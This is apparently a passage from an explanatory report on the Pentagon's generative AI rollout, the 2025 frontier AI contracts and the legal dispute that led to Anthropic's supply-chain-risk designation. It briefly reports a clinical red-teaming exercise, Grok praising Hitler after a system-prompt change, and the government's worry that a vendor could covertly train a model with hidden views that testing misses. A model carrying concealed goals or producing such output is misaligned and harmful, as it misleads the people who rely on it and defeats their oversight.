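A more technical dispute was over Gemini's sources. CDAO said that checking answers against Google Search made them reliable and "dramatically" reduced hallucinations. A defence official said that the platform drew by default on stored copies of web pages, which he considered "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Earlier military chatbots had searched collections that their users chose. Users could switch the web material off, but the official doubted that beginners would know to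 look for the setting. Neither side gave an error rate, and both claims could be true, because web search can stop a model from inventing a fact and still lead it to a bad page.

Outside experts worried mostly about how people would use the tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned against overconfidence in systems that can fail badly. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, pointed out that users cannot simply wipe sensitive information from a system after entering it. Both also expected real benefits, and Withers thought giving staff several models made sense because different models are good at different things.

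A few months after the launch, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tested the platform again. DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* gives his more specific list of faults. He found that the platform analysed data well but could not produce a downloadable spreadsheet, so users had to copy the text and build their own. Its document generator failed regularly, and the platform kept no memory between chats. Schaeffer had made an agent that wrote a news briefing each morning, but it could not email the briefing to anyone, including him. He thought the platform had improved and that its secure handling of data was a real achievement.

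### New models and a shortage of computing power

Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, nearly seven months after the Pentagon announced ChatGPT's addition. Both had Impact Level 5 approval, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Claude did not join them, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on its use. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier, although GenAI.mil had by then relied on Google alone for almost nine months.

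The new versions offer some of the features Schaeffer missed. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Grok for Government has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks", and that ChatGPT Mil lets staff organise files into projects and build custom assistants. Users can also put the same question to all three models, though all three could agree on a wrong answer.

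In September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks. Limited computing power may slow this. Cameron Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He wanted staff to use models no larger than their tasks required. Bullock had described the same shortage in 2024, when NIPRGPT was five months old. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for supercomputers and other computing infrastructure.

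### Counting users

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by early February 2026, 1.2 million in April and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September Mazol still gave a total of 1.7 million, but two days later Graham reported more than two million users in a single week. These figures cannot both be right if they count the same people. Mazol's was probably out of date, because it was almost the same as the July figure.

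Some of the comparisons are less reliable. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but Mazol later put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. Both men measured the platform's growth from a baseline of 80,000 generative AI users, which Mazol dated to the start of the administration and Michael to December 2025. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT, unless it counts only regular users.

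The activity counts need similar care. CDAO reported nearly 40 million prompts when the platform reached a million users. That averages about 40 each, but some people may have used it steadily while many others tried it once. In April Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). But Schaeffer found that the agent tool mostly made customised chatbots, so the number of automated tasks may be lower.

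### Evidence of better work

The most concrete claim of time saved comes from the Army. Its staff used the Ask Sage workspace to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article credited in its headline to the platform itself. At an estimated ten minutes per description, the work would have taken people about 50,000 hours, Defense One (2025) reported. This is a plausible use of a language model because the task is large, repetitive and text-based. But the Army did not say how many descriptions were correct or how long people spent checking them.

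The evidence for GenAI.mil's benefits is mostly anecdotal. Glassman told a short-staffed team to use it for a report to Congress, and about a week later the team called the result its best in five years. He did not identify the report. Michael spoke of cutting such a job from 200 hours to five, but only as an illustration. In June 2026, CDAO said that staff were cutting "many tasks from months to days". *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a Mack Institute paper by Andrew Stiles and Serguei Netessine, forecasts a potential productivity gain of up to 17 per cent across the military.

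No published study compares similar Pentagon staff doing the same work with and without GenAI.mil. The logistics trial that Strohmeyer described in 2024 had that design, but he gave no scores. Glassman said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for every gain, and likened the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. He is right that the total gain would be hard to measure, but measuring the gain on a single task would be much easier. The Pentagon could assign the same report to two teams, let only one use the chatbot, and have reviewers compare the time taken and the errors without knowing which team used it.

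## The 2025 contracts with four AI companies and the dispute over safeguards

In the summer of 2025, CDAO hired four leading American AI companies to do work similar to the cell's. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract on 16 June, and CDAO added Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, so together they could have cost eight times the cell's budget. Less than eight months after the July awards, the Pentagon cut off Anthropic and declared it a supply chain risk because they could not agree on who decides how the military may use an AI model.

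### What $200 million meant

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the money it has legally committed can be far less. The government committed just under $2 million to OpenAI when it made the award, about 1 per cent of the ceiling, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. CDAO announced only the ceilings for the other three companies. The combined $800 million ceiling therefore does not show how much the Pentagon has spent, and no actual total has come to light.

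OpenAI's contract was an "other transaction agreement", which the Pentagon uses to develop prototypes without following many of its normal purchasing rules. The work was due to finish in July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* that the contract could lead to a follow-on production agreement, under which a successful prototype could be used more widely. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

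The companies were to build prototypes of agentic workflows. OpenAI said its work might include health care for service members and their families, the analysis of purchasing data, and cyber defence. CDAO also wanted access to the companies' engineers, whom one official called critical for building the workflows.

All three examples fit the cell's list of 15 areas, and the award notice used the same division into warfighting and enterprise work. But CDAO's July announcement doesn't mention the cell, and CDAO made the awards under its own purchasing authority. The contracts probably continued the cell's programme, though no public evidence shows that the cell managed them.

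It is also unclear what the companies delivered. No list of finished workflows has become public, although OpenAI's completion date has passed. Three of the companies have put chatbots on GenAI.mil, but these are general chatbots, not agents built for particular missions. Military use of Anthropic's model, Claude, doesn't show what the company delivered under its contract either, because defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had also been getting a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors since March 2025, four months before Anthropic's own contract.

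### Testing the models

CDAO had prepared some safeguards before it signed the contracts. It had adapted its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments for project teams to work through, to generative AI. It also planned to spend $10 million on tools for testing models.

In January 2025, only three weeks after the cell's launch, CDAO announced the results of a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and found over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. CDAO ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, through a red-teaming programme separate from the cell's four pilots. The problems were not confirmed, so the total doesn't show how dangerous the models would be in a clinic, but the exercise does show that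 medical staff could identify many possible problems before patients were involved.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought CDAO had signed the four contracts too quickly. She told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than CDAO had taken to award them. Based on published evaluations, she thought the companies' models would probably fail the standards for systems that support critical military work. CDAO, by contrast, presented the speed of the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy technology as fast as the technology develops.

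Khlaaf acknowledged that some research and experimental contracts may not need such checks. That weakens her complaint about the signing dates, because the contracts were for prototypes and the Pentagon could still test a model before using it. Anthropic's head of public sector work told the California court that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested every new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the government relied on his account in its own argument. Testers gave each model realistic prompts and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people, but neither side published the scores.

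Her objection to xAI was more specific. Shortly before the July awards, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf blamed a change xAI had made to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. She thought all commercial models shared this danger, because a company or an enemy could nudge one towards a particular view. Grok's later security approval for GenAI.mil concerns data protection and does not rule out another such episode.

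### Fewer people to do the checking

Khlaaf also pointed to cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the cut to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered.

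The reorganisation streamlined some procedures, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. The staff had 173 weapon programmes to oversee. The cuts are a stronger argument against the Pentagon's testing in general than against the four AI contracts, because none of the companies' prototypes is known to have been on the office's oversight list. The cuts would matter more to the contracts if AI agents moved from desktop tasks into weapons.

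CDAO's own team for responsible AI was small too. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. At that time the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The services and agencies are responsible for their own systems, so the three people did not have to check every use themselves. CDAO's job was to give the services and agencies guidance, tools and a place to solve shared problems.

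The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum for discussing safeguards, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials said this was because they had other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit, which was itself a safeguard, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report. Four Pentagon organisations told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with.

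GAO also asked ten organisations about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that four respondents knew of no requirements for their system that matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten cases out of 378 are too few to estimate how common such gaps are.

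GAO recommended that CDAO set out the council's responsibilities and how often it should meet, and deal with its shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still had no charter when GAO published its report.

### "Any lawful use"

By then the Pentagon had also changed what it meant by responsible AI. In his strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" on the subject with "hard-nosed realism". He called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

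Anthropic's usage policy was one of the obstacles. By January it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The policy was a contractual promise with no technical controls to enforce it. Anthropic could not enforce the limits itself because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

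The disagreement began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, who by then supervised CDAO.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

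The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and began to remove Claude from its systems.

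Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. Yet in June 2025 OpenAI said that all work under its contract must follow its usage policies, which then prohibited developing or using weapons, a rule that is hard to reconcile with a contract allowing any lawful use. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

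### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law already govern the armed forces, so a supplier should not add rules of its own. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that view, Anthropic's limits would prevent nothing the Pentagon wanted to do, but they could leave commanders unsure what the company might object to during an operation.

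Michael told the court that, in December 2025, Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he was right, this would be a serious drawback in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, concluded more generally that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. His institute, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position, and he had filed a brief for the Pentagon.

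Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This is the best answer to Parnell, because a ban on illegal surveillance does not cover surveillance that is legal but was impractical before AI could analyse the results. A commander also can't determine from a legal standard whether a model is good enough for the task.

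The Pentagon's strongest practical argument is that it can reject Anthropic's safeguards and buy from someone else. Anthropic agreed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. The court cases were therefore about whether the government could go beyond ending the relationship and treat the company as a security threat.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws with similar purposes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

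| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a Pentagon purchasing law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other actions under challenge | Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings by contractors | None |
| First decision | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
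| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that this meant covert acts, which did not include openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and to a fair process, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, as the law required him to. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company, provided it. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

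The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic. Its majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Because each court ruled on a different law, the Pentagon could lose in California and still keep Claude out of its systems.

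### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

Michael set out the security case in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation and leave the Pentagon with a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To replace the model, Anthropic has to supply a whole new one, which then goes through testing. The government did not rebut this, and by the summer it had largely dropped the claim about access.

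It relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might quietly train a model to reflect the company's own moral views before delivery, and that the Pentagon might not notice. This argument is much harder to dismiss, because testing can cover only a sample of a model's behaviour and Task Force Lima had already found that nobody can fully explain how these systems reach an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

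But Google, OpenAI and xAI could do the same thing. Khlaaf had made this point about all four companies in July 2025, when she argued for more independent testing. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public. The government answered that trust matters because tests cannot settle the question, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic. It cited the company's statements to the press and an executive's question about the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

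The government's conduct makes its fear of sabotage harder to believe. Until March 2026 it had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic, and it had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. A few days before Hegseth called the company a danger, he threatened to compel it to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April officials were discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin read this as evidence that the government wanted to punish the company for speaking out.

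The government, by contrast, argued that the continued talks showed it was not punishing speech, because otherwise it would have broken them off after Amodei's public statements. It also said it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit focused more on the wartime setting when it refused to pause the designation in April. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

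### The request for a rehearing

The September ruling also matters to other suppliers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that more kinds of conduct could now make a company a supply chain risk, and that contractors cannot be sure which. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition.

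Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the petition. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, especially as full courts grant few such petitions. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no decision has come to light since.
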